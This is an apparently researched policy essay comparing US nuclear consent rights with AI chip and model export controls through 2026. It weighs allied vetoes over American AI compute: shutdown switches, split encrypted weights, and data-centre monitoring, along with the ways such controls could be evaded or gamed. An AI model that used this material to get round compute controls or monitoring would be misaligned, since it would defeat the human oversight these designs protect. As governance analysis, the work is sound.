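Proliferation risk also does not easily explain why some recipients get looser terms than others. India tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, yet it has advance consent for reprocessing, while South Korea is a party to the treaty and has to request consent. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has spoken openly about matching an Iranian bomb, but his government obtained looser terms than the Emirates did. American officials may have worried more about India and Saudi Arabia than about South Korea or the Emirates, but they also wanted India as a strategic partner and reactor sales to Saudi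 Arabia.

Fear can give a supplier a reason to ask for a consent right. It does not give the recipient a reason to agree.

### Laws that tie negotiators' hands

Domestic law can strengthen a government's bargaining position. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator who cannot make a concession may get a better deal than one who can. If American diplomats can show that Congress forbids a weaker agreement, the other government has to accept the minimum terms or go without an agreement.

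This worked to some extent with Japan, which got advance consent only by accepting a new agreement that met the 1978 act's requirements.

Laws can also make threats of punishment more believable. CNAS, a Washington security policy research institute, noted in 2019 that the United States at first had no sustained record of non-proliferation sanctions, so other governments could doubt its threats. From the 1970s Congress required penalties for certain violations, which left presidents less room to overlook them.

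But automatic penalties can weaken a threat if they continue whatever the other side does. CNAS complains that Washington has kept punishing adversaries even after they limited their nuclear programmes. In Gerzhoy's theory, too, a threat works only if the target believes that compliance will bring relief. American law created a version of this problem at Tarapur, because India could not restore its fuel supply merely by complying on reprocessing.

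Presidents have also obtained exceptions to the law when they wanted them, through the waivers for Euratom and the special legislation for India. Most American agreements already contained a consent right over reprocessing before the 1978 act required one. Legislation has mainly determined the form of American consent rights and which recipients need a special exemption, and has had much less effect on how freely the United States gives its consent.

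### Swiss ammunition in German hands

Switzerland's refusal to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine tests these ideas outside the nuclear field. In April 2022, Swiss officials rejected two German requests, one of them for shells for the Gepard anti-aircraft tank (Euronews, 2022). Germany asked again in October for permission to send about 12,400 rounds. *No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine*, from the Swiss economic affairs agency SECO, explains that neutrality and the War Materiel Act both ruled it out. Swiss companies had supplied the shells decades earlier, as Swissinfo reports, so Switzerland had no delivery to withhold. Yet Germany, with roughly ten times the population, kept asking for permission when it could have just sent them. Power cannot explain why Germany complied. Switzerland refused because of its own laws, and fear of what Germany itself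 might do with the shells seems irrelevant. Germany probably obeyed at least partly because it sells arms under similar conditions and wants its own customers to honour them. But future buyers could go elsewhere, and about 80% of Swiss arms exports go to European countries, according to *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (Keaten, 2026). On 29 November 2026, 54.3% of Swiss voters approved looser rules. *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that buyers will no longer need Swiss consent for every re-export, though the government can still require it on grounds of foreign policy, neutrality or security. Switzerland thus weakened a consent right it had successfully enforced, in order to keep its customers. President Guy Parmelin argued that the Swiss arms industry could not survive on domestic orders alone.

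### Why a strong state might bind itself

None of the four explanations fully accounts for Washington's refusal to use Urenco's uranium for tritium. John Ikenberry, a scholar of international relations, offers a general theory of such restraint in *After Victory* (2001).

Ikenberry considers a state that has just won a major war. It has more power than it can expect to keep, and weaker states fear that it will either dominate or desert them. It could force them to cooperate, but that would take a lot of resources and might work only as long as its advantage lasted. Instead, it can accept limits on its own power through treaties and institutions that also give the weaker states a voice. They then have less reason to resist its leadership, and the arrangements may continue to serve its interests after its power declines. Ikenberry thinks democracies are especially suited to this bargain because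 other governments can observe and influence their decisions.

Parts of the nuclear record fit this explanation, including the matching rights for Australia and Canada, the equal wording of the treaty with Japan, the rule on tritium and the lenient terms for Euratom in 1958.

In each case, though, the United States gave up little by restraining itself compared with what it hoped to gain. Even the tritium rule, which did cost money, left the weapons programme free to use American uranium. Ordinary self-interest may be enough to explain why a state binds itself only where it gives up little.

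American policy towards its allies was also less restrained than Ikenberry suggests. Successive US governments considered withdrawing forces from Europe in the 1950s, and a threat to abandon an ally is central to Gerzhoy's German case. Institutions did not remove that threat, because the United States could still leave.

In the early 1960s Washington discussed a proposal that went much further, a Multilateral Force of ships with nuclear missiles and crews from several NATO countries. It would have given allies some share in controlling nuclear weapons, rather than uranium or spent fuel. President Johnson's administration dropped this means of reassurance and relied on troops, consultation and pressure to keep West Germany from building its own bomb. Miller, reviewing Gerzhoy's evidence, notes that West Germany began to show interest in nuclear weapons again after that decision, which suggests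 that it had valued the promise of shared control as well as American troops.

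## 2022 to 2026: who holds consent over AI chips and models

The nuclear consent rights all rested on agreements that other governments had signed, whereas the United States controls AI chips under its own export law and doesn't need another government to sign anything. Since October 2022 the United States has used that law to decide who may buy the most advanced chips, and in June 2026 it used the same law to cut foreigners off from two AI models.

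### Export licences as consent rights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. An American company needs a licence to ship a controlled chip to a restricted country. A foreign owner may also need one to send the chip to another country or transfer it to someone else in the same country. The retransfer condition in Section 123 does much the same for nuclear material.

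The controls also reach goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can fall under American law if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it was made with equipment that is. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American but relies on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make its most advanced chips. A sale of those chips from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need permission from Washington. In nuclear cooperation agreements, the phrase "produced through the use of" similarly extends American consent rights to plutonium.

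In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to some foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip, and counted chips made with American machines as American. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that this covers effectively every chip.

BIS can rewrite these controls without asking the buyer's government, and it has done so repeatedly. Under a nuclear 123 agreement, by contrast, the buyer's government accepts American conditions but also gets terms it can hold Washington to.

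### The diffusion framework of January 2025

The early controls were aimed mainly at China. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set terms for the whole world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains how it sorted countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy advanced chips without limit.
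- Most other countries could each import computing power equal to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, at a cost of roughly $1.25 billion. This tier included Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, all of them NATO members.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal.

The cap limited total computing performance, so it allowed fewer chips as chips improved. By CSIS's figures, it allowed only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

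Companies could get more chips through a form of advance consent. A firm from a middle-tier country that met strict security requirements and won the approval of four American departments could have installed about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. American companies could get a single authorisation to build in most of the world, but they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States, at least three-quarters in the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

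The closest parallel with nuclear law concerned model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. If a company had trained an advanced model on American-controlled chips, the weights would also have come under American export controls, unless the company published them. The United States would have had a claim on the model much like its claim on plutonium produced in an American-supplied reactor.

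BIS never enforced the AI diffusion rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by the research firm Kharon.

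Competition from new sellers explains this retreat less well than it explains the loosening of nuclear terms. CSIS judged early in 2025 that China's Huawei was at least one to two generations behind Nvidia and could not fill the gap in the short term. But American companies wanted the sales, and foreign governments resented the ranking. Fear of future competitors may also have mattered more than competition from existing ones, since CSIS had warned that middle-tier countries might respond by building a less advanced AI industry of their own, beyond American control.

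### The Gulf deals

That same week, President Trump toured the Gulf and announced chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) reported that the first phase of the Saudi deal would let the state-backed company Humain buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. The administration was also reportedly considering selling the Emirati company G42 the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that would be enough to build the world's largest AI training cluster.

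They expected many of the terms to stay secret, so they listed the conditions that a good agreement should contain. Several resemble those in nuclear cooperation agreements. The buyer would need American authorisation to re-export the chips or transfer them to anyone else, and would report regularly on where the chips were and how it protected them. It would also cut its ties with Chinese investors and suppliers, and limit how far Chinese customers could use the chips remotely to train advanced models. These were recommendations, and the two governments may have agreed to something weaker.

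Their argument about enforcement applies to chip exports generally. AI chips are more like reactor fuel than like a reactor because they last only three to five years, so a buyer that breaks its promises risks being refused a licence for replacements. But a data centre that lost its licence could keep using the chips it already had, just as India kept the spent fuel at Tarapur after American deliveries stopped.

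### The rules in force in December 2026

American policy has since loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In December 2025, the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In May 2026, new guidance clarified that the licence requirements could apply to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. It restores the earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include China, Russia and the Gulf states. It also extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert chips. Buyers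 in those five countries are exempt if they have an American parent company, but the seller must report the transaction.

The rule also covers remote access, in which a Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips rents time on them in another country. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop such arrangements from bypassing the limits on physical shipments. Sellers now need a licence, wherever the buyer is, if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each.

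The requirement can also apply after the sale. If a Japanese cloud company bought its chips without needing a licence and later wanted to rent a thousand H100s to a Chinese firm, it would need American permission for the change of use, even if it had bought the chips second-hand. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

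This comes closest to a nuclear consent right, because it governs what an owner in an allied country does with equipment it has already paid for. But US control over chips is now narrower than US control over nuclear fuel in one respect. With the rule on weights gone, the United States has no standing claim on a model just because a foreign company trained it on American chips.

### Eighteen days in June

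Washington's control over the models that American companies run themselves turned out to be much stronger. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

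An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Users could then have used the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Access came back in stages:

1. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved its use by American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter gave no exemption for Fable 5.
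2. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.
3. Anthropic made Fable available again worldwide the next day.

In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

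The order's legal basis was open to challenge. Lutnick relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown notes that this rule names particular countries, such as China and Russia, and that nobody had used it to require licences for every foreigner. BIS had said in three published opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would have given BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The November rule avoids part of this difficulty by requiring a licence for the chips in a data centre instead of for their remote use.

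The order was easier to enforce than any nuclear consent right. If Japan or India had defied a refusal, the plutonium would have been in its own buildings. Foreign users of Fable and Mythos were only paying for a service that Anthropic could turn off.

Allied governments also had none of the protection they have in nuclear trade. Euratom's agreement makes it very hard for Washington to suspend its consent to reprocessing. In June, Washington was able to act with only a letter from one cabinet secretary to one company.

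### How the allies responded

The EU mostly asked for access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 1 July that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos. The EU hoped to get the model through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic planned to extend to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Regnier said the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. An EU delegation was in the United States to arrange a wider technology dialogue, but Regnier insisted that European legislation was "not up for negotiation".

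Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should have a say in the controls, so that governments applied similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI.

In these remarks, neither Brussels nor Abu Dhabi threatened to withhold anything from the United States. The Emirates may have had little to withhold, but the EU includes the Netherlands, the only source of the machines that make the most advanced chips.

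### What the allies supply

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts more than 50 points in the semiconductor supply chain where a single region has over 65% of the world market. American companies lead in chip design and much of the design software. Four other governments have jurisdiction over steps that are just as hard to replace.

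| Government | What its companies supply | Legal power over exports | How it has used such powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | EU law lets members control unlisted goods for public security or human rights | Licences for chipmaking tools since 2023 |
| Japan | Ultra-pure materials and chipmaking machinery | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 | Licences for 23 types of tool since 2023; for chemicals sold to South Korea in 2019 |
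| South Korea | Memory chips from Samsung and SK Hynix | Export lists, limits on particular buyers, and an industrial technology law | Blocked transfers of technology to China |
| Taiwan | TSMC's manufacture of advanced processors | Export lists, limits on particular buyers, and rules on its own citizens and firms | Restricted help for China's chip industry |

All four could therefore require a licence for at least some of what American AI depends on. CSIS's survey lists no case of any of them using these powers against the United States, and none seems to have come to light since. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 resulted from a reported deal with Washington and served American policy towards China. The Korean and Taiwanese restrictions also concerned China.

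An ally that wanted a consent right over American AI compute would also lack a ready legal means of controlling what is later done with its exports. A Dutch licence covers the lithography machine, but it gives the Dutch government no claim on the chips that TSMC makes with it in Taiwan, or on the American data centre that buys them. CSIS found that no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Allied controls on how a buyer uses exported goods are mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and certain military purposes. The allies can still refuse to ship, as Canada did with its uranium in 1977.

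Without such a rule, one American ally can restrict chipmaking supplies to another, as Japan did to South Korea. In July 2019 Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners and began to require individual licences for hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals, which Korean chipmakers needed. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese companies then moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This suggests that such a restriction may not hold for long if the companies want to keep their customers.

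### American counter-leverage

Washington can restrict sales of allied products that rely on American technology. Elcano says that the foreign direct product rule bars allied companies from selling China goods made with even a minimal amount of American technology, and that US pressure led ASML and the South Korean memory makers to restrict their business there. In December 2024 the United States extended the rule to Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. It offered a possible exemption if Seoul adopted similar controls.

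The rule lets the United States forbid a Dutch or Korean sale to China, but not compel a sale to an American customer. If the Dutch government refused to license machines for American chip factories, the United States would have to retaliate in other ways, such as withholding American parts and software from ASML, restricting exports of AI chips to the Netherlands, or cutting off access to American models, as it did for everyone in June.

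If the United States and its allies withheld AI technology from each other, the allies would probably feel the effects first, even if the United States had as much to lose in the long run. Withholding a lithography machine reduces the number of chips that a factory can make later, but data centres already running would carry on. Stopping shipments of memory or finished processors would hurt American companies sooner, but South Korea and Taiwan, which are best placed to do that, rely heavily on American military support. The United States can cut off access to a model within hours if the model runs on American servers.

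The dependence still gives the allies bargaining power. Sojun Park argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026) that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the countries that make memory chips and chipmaking machines, and that it should offset the uneven costs its controls impose on them. This would compensate allies without giving them a say over what Americans do with the chips.

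### Pax Silica

US partners could ask for a say over AI chips and models through Pax Silica, a forum the State Department launched in December 2025. Its members supply minerals, components, manufacturing, energy or money for AI. The founding declaration, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Elcano calls it a non-binding declaration of intent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in March that it had no licensing requirements.

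Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said at one signing that members were saying "no to weaponised dependency", according to Central Chronicle's *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*. But membership did not exempt anyone from the June order. The EU joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By then, Europeans had been without Fable and Mythos for 13 days.

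The commitments that followed mostly restrict the partners. That same week, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In August, the trade site ChinaTechNews reported that the State Department had prepared a letter telling the signatories to choose between American and Chinese frameworks for AI cooperation.

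On 15 November the United States signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and Britain. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and five proposed working groups, including one on security and resilience. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments. Neither account mentions a vote, a veto or a right to be consulted before the United States changes its export rules.

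BIS announced its new chip rule on the day Singapore signed the declaration. Four days later, Singaporean companies without an American parent needed a US licence to buy advanced AI chips.

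## What an allied veto over American AI compute would need

Notice of the November rule would have helped Singapore's companies plan their purchases. The proposals for an allied veto over American AI have a larger purpose, to stop one government, or a faction inside it, from using frontier AI to seize power. A leader normally needs thousands of officials, soldiers and engineers to cooperate. If AI systems could do most of their work, a small group controlling those systems might need hardly anyone else.

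An allied veto over American AI compute would be a reverse veto, in which weaker partners hold a consent right over the strongest partner's use of its own capability. The nearest nuclear cases are the promises that keep European and Australian enrichment technology out of American warheads, but those promises cover only what the allies supplied.

### Three proposals

The most concrete plan is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which the research organisation Forethought published as unfinished work in January 2026. Under the plan, a single international project would build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and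 the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply parts of the chip industry.

Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than a single democracy. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so several leaders are less likely to agree to seize power together than one is to try it alone. Each country would also fear domination by the others and demand checks on their power. This reasoning works best if the members have similar power, but the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone.

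Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would get none. The United States would own 52%, the eight other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. If companies bought all of it and the project counted votes out of the other 77 points, the United States would have 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, and could meet the first requirement alone. It would still need five of the eight other founders to meet the second, so any four of those allies could block a decision.

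The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out that second requirement. Neither version lists starting a training run as a major decision, so the American majority could apparently approve one. Enforcement under the draft treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any enforcement against itself.

Forethought adds physical safeguards to the voting rules. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to shutdown switches. The project would also encrypt and divide the model weights so that at least six of the nine founders would be needed to unlock them. One suitable method, Shamir's Secret Sharing, hides a key in a curve that any six points determine. Each founder holds one point, and five points reveal nothing about the key. However, a model has to be decrypted to run, so this protects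 a stored copy better than a running one.

The draft treaty keeps the rule on where the data centres go but omits the switches and the divided weights. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says in a footnote that, "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for" the switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and may destroy its own. If the founders divided the chips in proportion to their ownership shares, the eight allies together could destroy only 15% of them.

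In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, modelled partly on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security. Belfield considers several voting systems but expects the United States to reject them, since they could cause gridlock or leave it outvoted. Allies would instead be free to object and to leave, though the United States would keep the data centres if they left. They would also learn about large training runs, which would be harder to hide than in a purely national project.

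A separate plan in the same paper comes closer to a veto. Chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, which Belfield calls "akin to distributing a veto". The plan's main purpose is to make smuggled chips useless, but it could also restrain the US government if it covered American data centres.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own AI companies to a common standard, share the benefits with other countries, and deny chips to those that refuse to join. O'Keefe suggests that members might want procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of more powerful members, but gives them no veto. The main penalty is expulsion and loss of access to frontier hardware and software. That would be a serious threat to a small member but a weak one to the United States, which designs the leading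 chips and runs most of the leading models. O'Keefe also doubts that governments would regulate their own AI projects as readily as private ones, which leaves a large gap in the proposal if the danger comes from a government.

Only Forethought's plan would give allies a real veto, and most of that veto depends on provisions missing from its draft treaty.

### What the allies could withhold

The allies' bargaining power comes from Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials, Korean memory and Taiwanese chipmaking. Supply is more concentrated here than in nuclear trade. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

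Forethought's list of founders does not match this leverage very well. Forethought leaves out Taiwan in the hope of making Chinese membership more likely, but Taiwan makes the finished processors that American companies would miss soonest. The list includes Australia and New Zealand, which supply little of the hardware, so the other members would have to bargain on their behalf.

Forethought suggests allies could threaten to stop supplying chips and machines, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI, or ban their citizens from working on it. Some might even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Forethought argues that these threats would not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions. That may be true of the voting rules, but a foreign shutdown switch is a much larger demand and would need a stronger threat.

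Allies might also build a rival project. Belfield imagines one that combines Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But Belfield doubts it would be fully credible. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, and neither their own forces nor a British or French nuclear guarantee looks like an adequate replacement.

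The United States has its own alternatives, but they would take time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that no country can make frontier chips entirely at home. American subsidies have brought some Taiwanese production to the United States, but in 2024 Belfield expected TSMC to keep its most advanced work in Taiwan. Uranium enrichment shows how slowly a country can recover a lost capability. The last enrichment plant using American technology closed in 2013, and limited production from its replacement is due in 2030. However, Washington was in no great hurry, and an allied embargo on chips would give it a reason to move much faster.

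### Reactors need fuel, but chips keep running

A reactor that replaces about forty fuel assemblies a year will probably run short of fuel within a year or two of losing its supplier, unless it has a reserve, and its output will then fall to zero. But a data centre that loses its chip supplier keeps the chips it has and can run them at full speed.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock of chips would otherwise grow at the same rate, a complete cut-off of new deliveries would leave the stock at 1 ÷ 2.5^*t* of its expected size after *t* years.

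| Time after the cut-off | Stock with the cut-off | Stock without it | Share of the expected stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Four weeks | 100 | 107 | 93% |
| Six months | 100 | 158 | 63% |
| One year | 100 | 250 | 40% |
| Two years | 100 | 625 | 16% |

Sales and total computing capacity need not grow at the same rate, but their growth rates have been close. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. It also sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. Slower growth would make a cut-off less damaging, because less growth would be lost.

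The second column stays at 100. Chips wear out, but most chips in a fast-growing stock are new. Even if every chip failed after exactly three years, only about a tenth of those in service would fail in the first year.

The effect might begin even later than the table suggests, because buyers need time to install chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million of those were running. If sales had then stopped completely, running compute could still have grown by a quarter as buyers installed the rest. The delay would be even longer if allies withheld lithography machines instead of chips, because existing factories would keep making chips.

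A supply cut-off would therefore do almost nothing in a crisis lasting weeks. A faction trying to seize power would still have all the chips it started with, and could use them to run existing models and train new ones.

The threat is more useful against a government that expects to stay in office for years. Falling to 40% of the expected computing power after one year, and 16% after two, would be a serious loss if China kept building. Allies could use that prospect to bargain for a veto in advance, but they would need something faster to enforce it.

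Models are also harder to account for than plutonium. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium that the reactor in the earlier example produces, about 184 kilograms a year, and nobody can duplicate it, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. An ally that disables one data centre may therefore find the same model running in another. AI chips, as O'Keefe notes, also have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does, so a veto that shuts down all the chips would also shut down services that the allies themselves use.

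### A condition on supplied machines

The simplest design would follow the agreement on Urenco's plant in New Mexico. The Netherlands could license ASML's machines on condition that nobody uses the chips made with them for certain purposes. That would require an export law that covers the chips as well as the machines, and no ally has one today.

If sales continued to rise at the current rate, a condition on every new chip would soon cover most American compute, even though it began late. Chips less than a year old would always make up about 60% of the stock, and chips less than two years old about 84%.

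The hard part is wording the restriction on use. "Peaceful" and "non-explosive" are fairly clear when applied to uranium, but a ban on using chips to seize power would leave allies arguing over whether an emergency order or a new surveillance programme broke it. Aarne and Petrie observe that malicious use often depends on what people do with the results of a computation, which the chip cannot detect.

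A narrower rule would be easier to check. For example, Forethought wants the project's rules for AI behaviour to prevent a model from being loyal to any single country or person. Allies could ask for that promise and for a right to test models for secret loyalties. They would still have a fixed limit instead of a veto, and would depend on Washington to interpret that limit as strictly as it has interpreted the rule on tritium.

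### Approval for each large use

The second design resembles case-by-case consent to reprocessing. An AI developer would need several governments' approval before each very large training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips with a built-in security processor that could prevent such a run from starting without the required signatures.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reviews 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and rates this one as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. Designers would still have to decide who keeps the signing keys, how to choose the signatories, and what happens if one does not answer. Japan and the United States argued over a similar question at Tokai in 1977, when each wanted wording that would let it prevail if they failed to agree. If silence counts as approval, an ally under pressure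 can let a run proceed without taking responsibility, but if it counts as refusal, one disorganised government can stop American AI development.

The rule would also need a threshold. Forethought's draft uses 10^27 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform, for training runs outside its project. Developers can avoid such limits by improving an existing model in smaller steps, training a new model on a larger one's outputs, or giving a finished model more computing power when it answers. A faction that already had a capable model might not need another training run.

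Approval would therefore have to cover large deployments as well. Aarne and Petrie include this possibility, although they expect it to be harder to build than a general power to disable chips. They do not expect governments to use the veto often. Its value would be in giving countries that are behind in AI a way to negotiate for slower development or shared technology. American consent rights over Japan worked similarly. Washington never refused a request, but it used Japan's need for approval to obtain armed escorts.

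### Shared physical control

The third design is the shutdown switch, which nuclear consent rights never included. Allies would share physical control, so their refusal would not depend on the United States obeying it. Of the three designs, only this one could work against a government already determined to break its promises.

In one version Ansari describes, a chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip stops unless a new cryptographic licence tops it up. Space is not the obstacle, because ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

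How quickly a veto takes effect would depend on how long each licence lasts. If chips renewed their licences monthly on staggered dates, a refusal would take about two weeks to stop half of them. Daily licences would let a refusal stop all the chips within a day, but a network failure could then stop them too. Governments would also have to agree on who may refuse. Suppose each of nine founders had a 2% chance a year of triggering a shutdown by mistake, or because of hacking or domestic politics. If any founder could act alone, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17% a year. Requiring four founders to act together would make accidents much rarer, but would also give Washington more opportunities to pressure or persuade one of the four.

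These switches do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, when the paper appeared, the system would have been ready between late 2031 and 2034, and the chips now in American data centres would still have no switch.

Allies could veto the use of data centres on their own territory without any new technology, since a government can cut the electricity to a building in its own country. But cutting the power would affect only the compute located there. If allies shut down only an international project's data centres, an American government could take over commercial ones. Epoch estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google alone owned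 about a quarter of it. An effective veto would therefore have to cover nearly every large data centre in the United States, including those that do no frontier training.

### Knowing what the chips are doing

Allies cannot object to a forbidden use they do not know about. Some monitoring is possible now. Ansari rates physical inspection of data centres as ready to use, and reports that software in cooperative data centres has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when an operator disguises the training. Such monitoring also does not reveal what a model is used for. The same model, running on the same chips, could find software flaws for a bank or for an attacker.

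Nuclear accounting is of limited help here. Under the proportionality rule, an ally whose machines made 40% of a data centre's chips might claim rights over 40% of its work. The operator could then assign harmless jobs to that share and sensitive ones to the rest, much as uranium firms swap obligations on paper. A condition that covered every advanced chip would prevent this, which is another reason ASML's position matters.

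Full monitoring would be a large undertaking. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, sets out a regime for limiting training. States would gather all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, check the hardware for tampering, and track chip production so that new chips go only to those centres. They would also restrict research that would undermine these limits. The United States would have to admit foreign monitors to sites that do military and intelligence work, or exempt those sites, which would leave the most dangerous uses outside the veto.

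Allies would also have to trust switches inside chips that American companies had designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample, perhaps one chip in a thousand. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding at least one. That might deter a government that needed many altered chips, but it would do little to deter one that needed to alter only a single chip to extract a model's weights.

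### Would Washington obey a refusal?

In March 2026 Spain refused to let the United States use two bases in Andalusia, Rota and Morón, for attacks on Iran. American forces had used the bases since 1953. The United States complied. It moved out 15 aircraft, including refuelling tankers, according to CTV News' *Trump says US will cut all trade with Spain*. But the tankers went to bases in Germany and France, according to Mexico Business News' *US Threatens Trade With Spain; Any Break Targets the EU*. Spain had stopped the use of its territory but not the operation.

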